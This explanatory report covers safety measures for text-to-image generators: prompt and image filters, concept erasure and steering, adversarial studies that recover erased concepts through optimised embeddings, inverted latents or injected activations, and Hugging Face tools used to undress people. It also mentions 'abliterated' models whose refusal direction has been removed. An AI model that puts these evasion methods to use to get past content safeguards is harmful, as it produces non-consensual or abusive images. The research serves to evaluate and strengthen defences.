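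Suppose a provider wants to block pictures of people wearing glasses. The prompt "an elderly librarian reading a newspaper" doesn't mention glasses, so a prompt filter may score it as safe. The generator may draw glasses anyway, because many of the librarians in its training pictures wore them. A word list can also make the opposite mistake. It would block "two glasses of wine on a table", even though nobody in the picture wears glasses.

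The same prompt can produce different pictures, because each picture also depends on the starting noise. If a filter is meant to block glasses and a prompt produces them 30 percent of the time, allowing the prompt lets those pictures through, while blocking it also blocks the 70 percent without glasses. Only a filter that checks the finished picture can separate the two groups.

A filter that checks the embedding works from something closer to what the generator receives, but the generator can still use information that the filter doesn't read. SafeGuider reads one row of CLIP's embedding, while Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers use all 77. On FLUX.1, a filter that reads only CLIP's embedding can miss details that reach the generator through T5. Qi and colleagues trained a separate network for T5, and their system then missed 6.4 percent of the sexual I2P prompts on FLUX.1.

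An image checker avoids this problem because it examines the result. But it is also a learned function with gaps, as the Safety Checker's poor results on violence show. Attack studies have found that people can search for inputs that a filter scores as safe but still produce the forbidden concept.

### Why most alarms can be false

When harmful prompts are rare, even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose that a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and that its filter detects 95 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones:

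| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Passed | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged prompts are harmful, or 4.5 percent. In general, if a share π of all prompts is harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Perfect detection would catch the last five harmful prompts but raise this share only to 4.8 percent. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.15 percent, SafeGuider's result on MS-COCO, would leave about 150 false alarms and raise the share to 39 percent.

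A test set in which half the prompts are harmful understates the share of a filter's alarms that would be false where harmful prompts are rare. Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. In a test set of 100,000 prompts, half of them harmful, it would flag 47,500 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, so 98 percent of its alarms would be correct.

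People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). A filter that wrongly blocked 2 percent of harmless requests would stop about 80 million pictures a week. Human reviewers couldn't check that many, so a provider has to make false alarms rarer or less disruptive to users. It could give flagged prompts a slower, more accurate check instead of refusing them at once. In the example, the second check would examine 2,093 prompts instead of 100,000, but it could clear some of the 95 harmful prompts by mistake.

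### Two filters with the same blind spot

A provider that cares most about misses can run two filters on everything and block whatever either one flags. If each filter misses 5 percent of harmful prompts and their errors are independent, both miss

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25 percent, which is one harmful prompt in 400. The price is more false alarms. If each filter flags 2 percent of harmless prompts independently, together they flag 1 − 0.98² = 3.96 percent, or about 3,956 of the 99,900 harmless prompts in the example.

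Without independence, the calculation for misses is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

If filter B misses half of the prompts that filter A misses, the combined miss rate is 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent, ten times what it would be if the filters' misses were independent. If B misses all of them, it adds no protection.

Filters that share a text encoder are unlikely to make independent errors. Latent Guard, SafeGuider and Disciplined Diffusion all use CLIP's text encoder for Stable Diffusion. If a harmful prompt's embedding closely resembles those of harmless prompts, each filter starts from the same misleading embedding. Similar training data would make their errors overlap even more.

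Filters do benefit from sharing an encoder with the generator. If CLIP's embedding loses a concept completely, Stable Diffusion 1.4 doesn't receive it either, so the filters can safely miss it. The dangerous prompts are those whose embeddings still contain the concept in a form that the generator can use but the filters haven't learned to recognise.

An image checker should overlap less with a prompt filter because it works from the picture. Still, the Safety Checker and Disciplined Diffusion's search for harmful patches both rely on CLIP's image encoder, which is paired with CLIP's text encoder. SHIFT's steering gate also relies partly on CLIP, so a prompt that misleads a CLIP-based filter might also switch the steering off. OpenAI's safety model has different evidence before and after generation, but if it misjudges what a policy forbids, it could make the same mistake both times.

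A provider can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same harmful prompts and counting how many get past both. If the filters' errors were independent, two or three of every 1,000 prompts would get past both on average, compared with about 25 for the overlapping filters in the example. The test should include kinds of prompts that neither filter saw in training, since shared blind spots are most likely there.

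## How suppressed models hold up under adversarial testing

Most of the failure rates so far come from prompts not written to defeat a safeguard. Adversarial testing uses inputs chosen to make the safeguard fail, and it usually finds far more failures. *Ring-A-Bell* (Tsai et al., 2024) used extracted concept representations in adversarial testing and found that both filters and concept erasure could fail. How easily erasure fails depends on how it changed the model.

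### Blocked access and removed ability

Suppose a provider erases churches from a model, and "a photo of a church" now produces a barn. The model may have lost the ability to draw a church, or it may still have the ability but the word "church" no longer triggers it. The barn looks the same either way, so testers can't tell which has happened from ordinary prompts.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a method can stop a model from drawing a concept such as churches. In "guidance-based avoidance", the method steers the model away from churches but leaves its ability to draw them intact. Other inputs should then bring churches back, and pictures of other things should hardly change. In "destruction-based removal", the model loses the ability, so no input should produce a church, but pictures of similar buildings may also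 get worse.

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects (such as churches and golf balls) and three artists' styles. The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognised concepts that should have survived.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised embedding | Picture begun by the original model | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
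|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

UCE and ESD-x change only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model. They do well on ordinary prompts and badly on everything else, as would be expected if they keep the prompt from reaching the concept but leave the concept in the model. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely, comes closest to removing it. It also does the most damage, since the classifier recognised only 52 percent of unrelated concepts afterwards, compared with 75 percent after UCE.

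The methods also differ in what the model draws instead of the concept. As Lu and colleagues increased the strength of gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures tended to settle on one replacement. This makes sense if the prompt still steers the model towards a church, for example, but the model can draw only the closest thing it has left. ESD produced more varied pictures, closer to what the model draws without a prompt.

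Some methods don't fully fit either account. The task-vector model resisted optimised embeddings, but it could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. STEREO's rate rose from 3 to 21 percent when the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps instead of the first 5. The layout forms early, so part of that increase may come from what the original model had already drawn.

The optimised embeddings have a similar problem. An embedding contains many numbers, which could describe a church in enough detail for a model to draw one without any stored concept of churches. Recovering a concept therefore proves that some input can produce it, but not that the model had stored it. Running the same test on a model trained without images of churches would show how much the input contributes. The study also does not cover abstract concepts such as violence, which matter most for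 safety filters.

Even the sampler, the rule that turns the network's predictions into denoising steps, affected the results. With a standard sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, the classifier recognised the erased concept in 13 to 20 percent of pictures from ESD and UCE models. A provider that lets users choose the sampler should test every option.

Steering methods such as CASteer, from Gaintseva and colleagues, block access to a concept without changing the weights that let the model draw it. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) also leaves the weights unchanged and describes its results as suppression while the method is active rather than permanent removal. That may be enough for a hosted service if the block covers every input the service accepts.

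### Inputs other than words

Image services increasingly accept more than text. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, audited three erasure methods with three kinds of input:

- text prompts, both ordinary and adversarial
- learned embeddings, which personalisation tools compute from example pictures so that a user can ask for a particular dog or vase
- inverted latents, which editing tools compute by running the denoising process backwards from an existing picture to its starting noise

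The concepts were ten harmless categories, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. An object detector found the requested object in 96.1 percent of pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows this percentage after erasure. "Original" and "erased" refer to the model that produced the embedding or latent. The latents were used with an empty prompt.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
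| Ordinary prompts | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embeddings (original) | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embeddings (erased) | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Inverted latents (original) | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted latents (erased) | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

Receler includes adversarial prompts in its training, and it was the only method that adversarial prompts didn't weaken. This training didn't protect it against attacks through latents. Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly disrupt the link between text and image instead of fully removing the concept.

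The learned embeddings support this conclusion better than the latents do. As Weng and colleagues acknowledge, an inverted latent contains most of the picture it came from. Inversion is nearly reversible, so running it backwards and then forwards through the same model should return roughly the same picture, whether or not the model could draw an airplane from scratch. The rates of 93 to 95 percent in the last row are therefore weak evidence about what the model has retained. They still matter to an editing service, although the user must already have a picture of the forbidden concept, and a check on uploaded images might catch it.

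Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE. At one denoising step, it uses cross-attention maps to find the part of the latent that corresponds to the erased concept and replaces that part with fresh noise. In the hardest test, the last row of the table, this lowered the rate to 35.1 percent for ESD, 54.4 percent for UCE and 42.2 percent for Receler, all still above the rates for ordinary prompts. IRECE also needs a model that can still locate the concept and that has cross-attention layers, which FLUX.1 doesn't have.

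### Probing the activations of an erased model

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) audits the internals of models that have had concepts erased. It covers 13 concepts and six erasure methods that change the model's weights: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, SPEED, MACE and SDErasure.

The audit starts from contrast pairs that describe the same scene with, for example, a cat or a dog. A sparse autoencoder trained only on the original model's activations translates both models' activations into the same set of features. For each feature, the software calculates how much of the difference between cat and dog survives erasure:

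R = μ_erased / μ_original, limited to between 0 and 1

Here μ is the average difference in the feature between the two prompts. If a feature is 4 units higher for cats in the original model and 1 unit higher in the erased one, R is 0.25, so erasure has reduced the difference by three quarters.

The researchers then tested whether the erased model still responds to the weakened features. They added a fixed direction built from 30 of these features, using values from the original model, and left the prompts and weights unchanged. As a control, they used random features with the same values. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with the control and the difference was significant.

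Of 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 had enough successfully erased pictures to audit. The concept came back in 40 of those 67. It came back in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 involving art styles or copyrighted characters and logos.

The total of 40 is generous because Shi and colleagues counted a combination if either of their two rules for choosing where to intervene worked. Separately, the rules recovered 22 and 37 combinations. The researchers call these results exploratory because they made some of their choices after seeing the test results. In a new test on cats erased with UCE, with everything fixed in advance, a cat appeared in 7 of 48 pictures (15 percent), compared with 76 percent in the exploratory table. Random features produced no cats. In a pilot on FLUX.1-schnell with a dog breed, the breed appeared in 11 of 48 pictures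 with the chosen features and 8 of 48 with random ones.

Detectors can also respond to fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. In a sample for cats and UCE, human raters judged that 10 of 20 pictures showed both a recognisable cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

The standard way to compute a concept vector is to take the mean difference between activations. On average, this vector restored concepts in 20 percent of pictures, compared with 40 percent for the selected features. For art styles, the mean difference did better, at 37 percent compared with 24 percent. Brushwork may involve small changes to many features, so a method that keeps only 30 features could lose much of it.

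After erasure, a network can often still generate a cat when given the original model's direction for one. It is unclear how much the erased model itself retains, because the direction also contains information about cats. In another control, the direction could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it.

### Training against adversarial inputs

Including adversarial inputs in training can make concept erasure more robust. The training alternates between searching for an input that still produces the concept and changing the weights so that this input no longer works. AdvUnlearn, STEREO and Receler all use some form of this method.

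*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods with its own, S-GRACE, which takes four minutes per concept. The table gives results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first two columns show the percentage of prompts that still produced nudity, and the last two give measurements for ordinary pictures.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Worst of three adversarial tests | FID | CLIP score |
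|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 92.3 | 100.0 | 14.05 | 31.34 |
| ESD (no adversarial training) | 14.0 | 80.0 | 14.36 | 30.12 |
| Receler | 26.8 | 42.3 | 14.10 | 31.02 |
| STEREO | 3.5 | 31.0 | 15.70 | 30.23 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.04 | 29.30 |
| S-GRACE | 2.1 | 14.8 | 15.01 | 29.44 |

Adversarial training helps, but the two most robust methods have the lowest CLIP scores. The gains are smaller for broader concepts. In the worst test, S-GRACE still failed on 38.6 percent of prompts for violence and 73.5 percent of those for illegal activity, which can take too many visual forms for a few training examples to cover.

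A safeguard can also look robust because the model is broken. When Yin and colleagues switched off the part of the training that preserves other concepts, the failure rate in one adversarial test fell from 12.7 percent to zero. But the model could no longer produce coherent pictures of anything, with FID rising from 15 to 87 and the CLIP score falling to 16.7. Yin and colleagues call such a model "trivially robust".

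S-GRACE changes only the text encoder, so the network that draws the picture keeps whatever ability it had. Its good results show how thoroughly training can block one way of getting the model to draw a concept, but not that the model has lost the ability to draw it. Yin and colleagues report that the method still fails one known test that uses learned embeddings.

### Changing the visual side

In *VisualErase* (October 2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues try to change how the model draws. They take pictures that contain the concept and edit each one so that only the concept changes. For example, a painting in Van Gogh's style becomes a realistic picture of the same scene. They then add noise to the original and train the model to denoise it into the edited version.

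Let z be the original picture's latent, z′ the edited picture's latent and ε the added noise. The noisy latent is αz + σε, where α and σ set the proportions of picture and noise. The model normally learns to predict ε, but here its target is

ε′ = (αz + σε − αz′) / σ

For one number in the latent, suppose z = 1.0, z′ = 0.4, ε = 0.5, α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6. The noisy value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, and the target is (1.1 − 0.32) / 0.6 = 1.3. A model that predicts 1.3 will estimate the clean value as (1.1 − 0.6 × 1.3) / 0.8 = 0.4, which is z′, the value from the edited picture.

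Training applies this target both with the prompt and with an empty prompt, because a model trained only with prompts could still draw the concept without one. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions on the edited pictures close to the original model's.

Xiang and colleagues ran seven adversarial tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Six use prompts or embeddings, and the seventh, TINA+, uses no text. Each cell below gives the highest success rate among the six, followed by the rate for TINA+, both in percent.

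| Model | Van Gogh's style | A celebrity's face | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 96 / 76 | 100 / 100 | 70.5 / 42.4 |
| STEREO | 4 / 46 | 0 / 94 | 1.1 / 47.5 |
| VisualErase | 0 / 0 | 8 / 6 | 0.1 / 0 |

STEREO nearly eliminated failures in the text-based tests, but the test without text recovered the celebrity's face 94 percent of the time. AdvUnlearn showed a similar gap for nudity in most of the tests. VisualErase eliminated the gap but made ordinary pictures modestly worse. FID rose from 14.0 to 14.7 for the Van Gogh model and to 15.5 for the nudity model, and CLIP scores hardly changed.

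When Xiang and colleagues trained only with prompts, TINA+ still recovered Van Gogh's style 66 percent of the time. Training only without prompts reduced this to 2 percent, and using both reduced it to zero. But using both gave an FID of 22.0, which fell to 14.7 when they added the term that protects other content.

Xiang and colleagues describe this as erasing the ability to generate the concept, but the training doesn't quite guarantee that. To turn a noisy Van Gogh into a realistic scene, the network has to respond to signs of Van Gogh in the latent, so it may still represent the style and have learned to replace it. If so, the model is avoiding the concept on the visual side, which is harder to bypass, but the concept hasn't been removed.

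The evidence is also narrow, covering only three concepts on one old model. Xiang and colleagues had developed TINA+, so they designed VisualErase with that weakness in mind. A method that passes every known test may still fail a new one. In November 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues presented a new test in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. It recovered concepts from eight erasure methods more effectively than the earlier tests they compared it with.

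### A steering defence against tests designed for it

Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DSS*, ran one of the more demanding evaluations of steering. Their method first checks whether an activation h resembles a reference s for the forbidden concept more than it resembles harmless references. If it does, the software moves h towards b, a weighted average of nearby harmless activations:

h′ = h + a(b − s), where a = (h − b) · (s − b) / [(1 + λ)‖s − b‖²]

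λ limits how far the activation moves. In the earlier example, faces without glasses averaged 1.5 units along the glasses vector and faces with glasses averaged 6.5. If these averages are the references, λ = 0 moves a typical face with glasses to 1.5, and λ = 0.25 moves it four fifths of the way, to 2.5.

The study states what the tester can do. Testers may know the algorithm and its thresholds, send as many prompts as they like and optimise embeddings, but they can't change the model or the safeguard. The results therefore apply to a hosted system that the user can't modify. The table shows the percentage of pictures that still contained the concept on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

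| Concept | Ordinary prompts | Public tests run against DSS | Tests designed for DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.0 | 13.0–19.5 | 17.5–25.5 |
| Weapons | 19.0 | 31.5–39.0 | 30.0–43.5 |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.0 | 8.5–13.0 | 13.5–25.5 |

DSS could fail on sexual content in one picture in four against a determined user, but a provider that tested only ordinary prompts would conclude that it never fails. Other safeguards did worse in the public tests. PromptGuard's failure rate for sexual content rose from 12 percent on ordinary prompts to between 63 and 76 percent on adversarial ones, though Gong and colleagues ran their rivals' methods themselves.

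In a test that targeted both the check and the correction, 23 percent of pictures still showed sexual content. In 7 percent, the check had missed the concept. In the other 16 percent, the software had steered the activations but not suppressed the concept. Moving activations along one direction can't remove parts of a concept that lie at right angles to that direction, so a more sensitive check alone wouldn't fix most of these failures.

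The test that targeted both parts succeeded less often on sexual content and weapons than a test that targeted only the correction. A perfect search that could target both parts should do at least as well as one limited to the correction, so the searches evidently missed some inputs that work. The measured rates are therefore lower bounds on what a better search would find.

### What a robustness claim needs

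A claim that a model is robust should state what the tester knows and can change, and it should include tests designed for the defence, as in the DSS study. It should also report the worst result as well as the average. Li and colleagues define resistance as

R = max over all tests of the success rate

By this measure, STEREO's result for the celebrity's face is 94 percent. The average over the seven tests is only 13 percent, which would badly mislead a provider because users need just one method that works.

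The number of pictures also matters. Yin and colleagues generated one picture per prompt, but a prompt that fails once in five attempts will usually pass such a test. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses 100 pictures for each erased concept. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* runs three adversarial tests three times each, with standard deviations between runs of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points.

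A method that passes every test may still fail sometimes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n. VisualErase had no failures in 50 tests of Van Gogh's style, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 tests without a failure. Several pictures from one prompt provide less evidence than the same number from different prompts, because failures tend to cluster by prompt.

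The tests should also cover concepts and wordings that the developers didn't use to tune the method. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) lists closely related concepts, prompts that combine several things, paraphrases, and changes of style or context. Results can vary widely even between simple objects. In *M-ErasureBench*, ESD still produced 59 percent of the requested automobiles but only 10 percent of the birds when given ordinary prompts.

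Adversarial tests need harmless prompts as controls, because a model that can no longer generate usable images would pass every test. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) includes the prompt "A photo of a person" in its evaluation of nudity erasure, which would show whether a model had stopped drawing people altogether.

The detector also needs checking. In the same kind of adversarial test for nudity, Yin and colleagues report a failure rate of 31 percent for STEREO, while Xiang and colleagues report zero. Yin and colleagues counted any body part NudeNet detected as a failure. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures, so they used a vision-language model that looks for recognisable explicit nudity. Much of the gap may come from this difference in method, and people would have to look at the pictures to tell which figure is more accurate.

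Robustness, like ordinary performance, has to be tested on the generator in use. Li and colleagues found that AdvUnlearn and STEREO had been tested or adapted only for the first generation of Stable Diffusion, so a provider that uses FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3.5 can't rely on the robustness figures for either method.

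## Who can change the internals, and what the law requires

Adversarial tests of a hosted system assume that the user can send inputs but can't edit the model. Someone with full access to the software doesn't need a clever input, because they can switch the safeguard off. Who has that access depends on where the generator runs:

| Safeguard | Hosted service | Platform for other people's models | User's own computer |
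|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on prompts or pictures | The operator adds or removes it | The author of each tool does, under the platform's rules | The user does |
| Concept vector | The operator adds or removes it | The author of each tool does | The user does |
| Weight edit | The operator makes or reverses it | Whoever uploads the weights does | The developer can make it before release, and the user can retrain the model afterwards |

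Konovalova and colleagues present SHIFT as a safeguard for hosted models because, if a company published a model's weights together with SHIFT's vectors, anyone could run the model without the vectors.

A weight edit reaches everyone who downloads the model because it is part of the file. The edit may leave much of the ability it targets intact, as the audits of erased models found, and users can retrain the model or look for an unedited copy. But either takes more effort than deleting the line of code that applies steering. A company that offers a model both for download and as a hosted service can therefore edit the weights before release and add steering to the hosted version. The hosted version is also easier to repair, because if the company finds a gap, it can compute a new vector from a few dozen prompts and apply it for every user at once. Copies that people have already downloaded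 don't change.

### Image-editing tools on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, hosted more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million "Spaces" in July 2026. Spaces are web pages that let anyone run a model in a browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) investigated whether people could use Spaces to make intimate pictures of others without their consent.

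On 25 June 2026, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task. They then used a language model to review the code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only 3 percent had code to check the output, mostly using Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker, and none checked prompts or uploaded images.

This review would miss a filter built into the model or run by an outside service that the Space calls. So the researchers also tested the models behind nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces with a plain request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Seven of the nine complied. Nine models are too few for a precise rate, but the result makes it unlikely that hidden filters explain the missing filter code. Gemini and ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

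To find out what people ask for, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces and logged the requests for a week. The Spaces always returned an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They sorted these with a vision-language model and checked a sample by hand.

Of these requests, 73 percent were sexual. Requests to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture made up 83 percent of the sexual requests, or about 61 percent of all requests. Women were the target in 95 percent of these cases. Of the sexual requests, 6.7 percent, or roughly 50, targeted a minor. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6 percent of all requests, so most targets were not celebrities.

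Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual. But it could also be too high. They logged no accounts, so one person who reworded a request five times after an error message would count five times. People whose requests ChatGPT refuses also have more reason to try an unknown Space than people who want to remove a background. The figure is therefore weak evidence about Hugging Face users in general, though even a much lower share would be serious for tools with no checks.

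### The platform's reply

Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. On 30 July 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to the company to ask how it enforces this. Her letter cites the company's reported reply to the study, in which Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards. The company said it was working on the problem but couldn't technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. WIRED reports that the company left many questions about moderation unanswered, and that some pages promoting "nudifying" services disappeared after its reporters got in touch.

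The technical objection is plausible, because each Space runs its author's own code and there may be no single point where every prompt passes in the same form. But instead of reading every prompt, Hugging Face could test the Spaces themselves and restrict those that fail. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that does this automatically. Such a test would make mistakes. If Hugging Face ran it on 100,000 Spaces and it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless ones, up to 1,000 authors would need a way to appeal. Handling those appeals would still take far less work than judging every picture.

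In response to the study, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting portal Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to Loupia (2026) in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

### Six image generators before an election

The operator of a hosted service can add filters at every stage, but has to choose to do so. These filters can stop many requests. In the month before the 2024 US election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the two main parties' candidates (Greene et al., 2025).

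The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six image generators in spring 2026 and again in October, shortly before the US midterms. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the first study, explained the design to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers asked the generators for fake evidence to support false claims that recur from election to election, such as fraud with mail ballots, and all six produced some.

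In October the researchers reran the same prompts. The table combines the results from Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

| Generator | Spring | October |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasional realistic fakes | Cartoons, and at least one refusal |
| Gemini | Visible watermark | More realistic pictures with no visible watermark, only an invisible one |
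| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Produced fakes | Little change |

Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, conclude that only OpenAI made real safety improvements. The title's claim is true of Google's and Meta's models but not of the other four companies'.

OpenAI also fixed an inconsistency between two versions of ChatGPT. In the spring, the fast version was more willing than the slower one to produce a realistic government memo. By October, the fast version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused. Companies still differ. In one of Ahmed's examples, one service left the incriminating detail out of a picture and another put it back.

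A concept vector against this kind of picture would be hard to build, because a fake memo looks like a real one and a vector for one would also affect the other. Turning the picture into a cartoon avoids the problem by changing the style instead of the subject. Steering can change styles too, although OpenAI may have used a simpler method, such as rewriting the prompt.

The tests measure what the generators will produce, not how many voters saw or believed a fake. Labels could help people recognise fakes, but most chatbots in the study failed to identify AI-generated pictures, including their own. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to embed information about a picture's origin and offer a free detection tool, but these chatbots still failed after it took effect in August. Norden points out that the Act doesn't require one company's tool to read another company's marks.

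### The EU ban

The European Union has gone further on intimate pictures by regulating the generators. In May 2026 its lawmakers agreed to ban nudification tools, as part of a package that the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents mainly as simplification. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records that the ban adds three provisions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices.

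The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) summarises the agreement. It covers sexual or intimate content made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to:

- companies or people who put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating such content
- those who put a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it
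- deployers, meaning those who use a system, if they use it to create such content

The second rule matters most for general image generators because it covers systems that weren't designed for abuse. The word "reasonable" leaves room for argument about how many failures are acceptable. A provider that combines filters with steering or weight edits, and tests them against adversarial inputs, should have a much better defence than the author of a Space with no checks.

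The AI Act is broader than the phrase "nudification apps" implies, so it may reach some of the tools on Hugging Face that Stan suggests a ban on apps will miss. It applies to AI systems of any form, and its exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to prohibited practices. But under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A Space therefore probably counts as a system, with its author as the provider, but a file of weights may not count on its own. Hugging Face's position as the host is less clear.

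People who run a model at home may also fall outside the ban. Bouchaud and Semenzin say it covers users who create such pictures, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A 2024 EU directive partly fills this gap by requiring member states to make it a crime to produce sexually explicit fakes of a person and then make them available to the public. Someone who makes such a picture but doesn't make it public might escape both laws, unless national law is stricter.

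### The US Take It Down Act

The main US law on the subject regulates publication instead. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures, including AI-generated ones, of identifiable people without their consent, or to threaten to do so.

Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that mainly host user-generated content to let people ask for such pictures to be removed. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the picture within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

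None of this requires a generator to have a filter or any other safeguard. A platform could comply by deleting a reported picture and still host the tool that made it. Hassan addresses that gap in a letter asking Hugging Face how a person can report a model or Space that someone used against them.

### The dispute over open weights

A company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of the model, but most of the research on steering depends on published weights. Outsiders can't compute a concept vector without access to the model's activations. The audits that found erased concepts still inside a model also needed to change its embeddings, noise or activations. The Brennan Center's researchers, who could only send prompts, could tell that ChatGPT had improved but not why. A company can give researchers access to a closed model, but it decides who gets access and what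 they may examine.

Access to the weights may also help investigators. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes ways to check, without generating illegal pictures, whether someone has fine-tuned a model on them. These include examining the model's embeddings and parameters. Controlled experiments are still needed to show whether the combined method works.

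Running an image generator locally also lets people edit private photographs without uploading them, and lets a medical illustrator do work that a hosted filter might block by mistake. Users can add safeguards too, for example to keep a school's image generator from producing violent images.

The argument for limits is that a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people on Hugging Face and another platform, Civitai. Takedowns often move such models elsewhere. After Civitai banned models of real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

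People can also remove safeguards from published weights. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, in July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. One of the tags, "abliterated", usually means that someone has removed a language model's direction for refusing requests, using the same arithmetic that can suppress a concept.

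Limits on release would be most effective for a model that is clearly better than those already available, for example at editing photographs of real people convincingly. Withholding a model that is no better than models people can already download would hinder researchers somewhat and hardly slow anyone else down.

For models that are already public, regulating the free browser tools looks more promising than regulating the weights. The people in AI Forensics' experiment used a web page, and many of them might not install and run a model themselves. Requiring checks on popular Spaces could prevent some abuse while leaving the weights available for research. How much it would prevent depends on how many users would switch to local software, which is getting easier as good models become small enough to run on home graphics cards.

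### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove unwanted pictures from the training data. Unlike a vector or a separate filter, this safeguard is part of the weights, so users can't switch it off. It might also avoid a weakness of concept erasure, which can leave the unwanted ability in the model, because the model would never have learned that ability.

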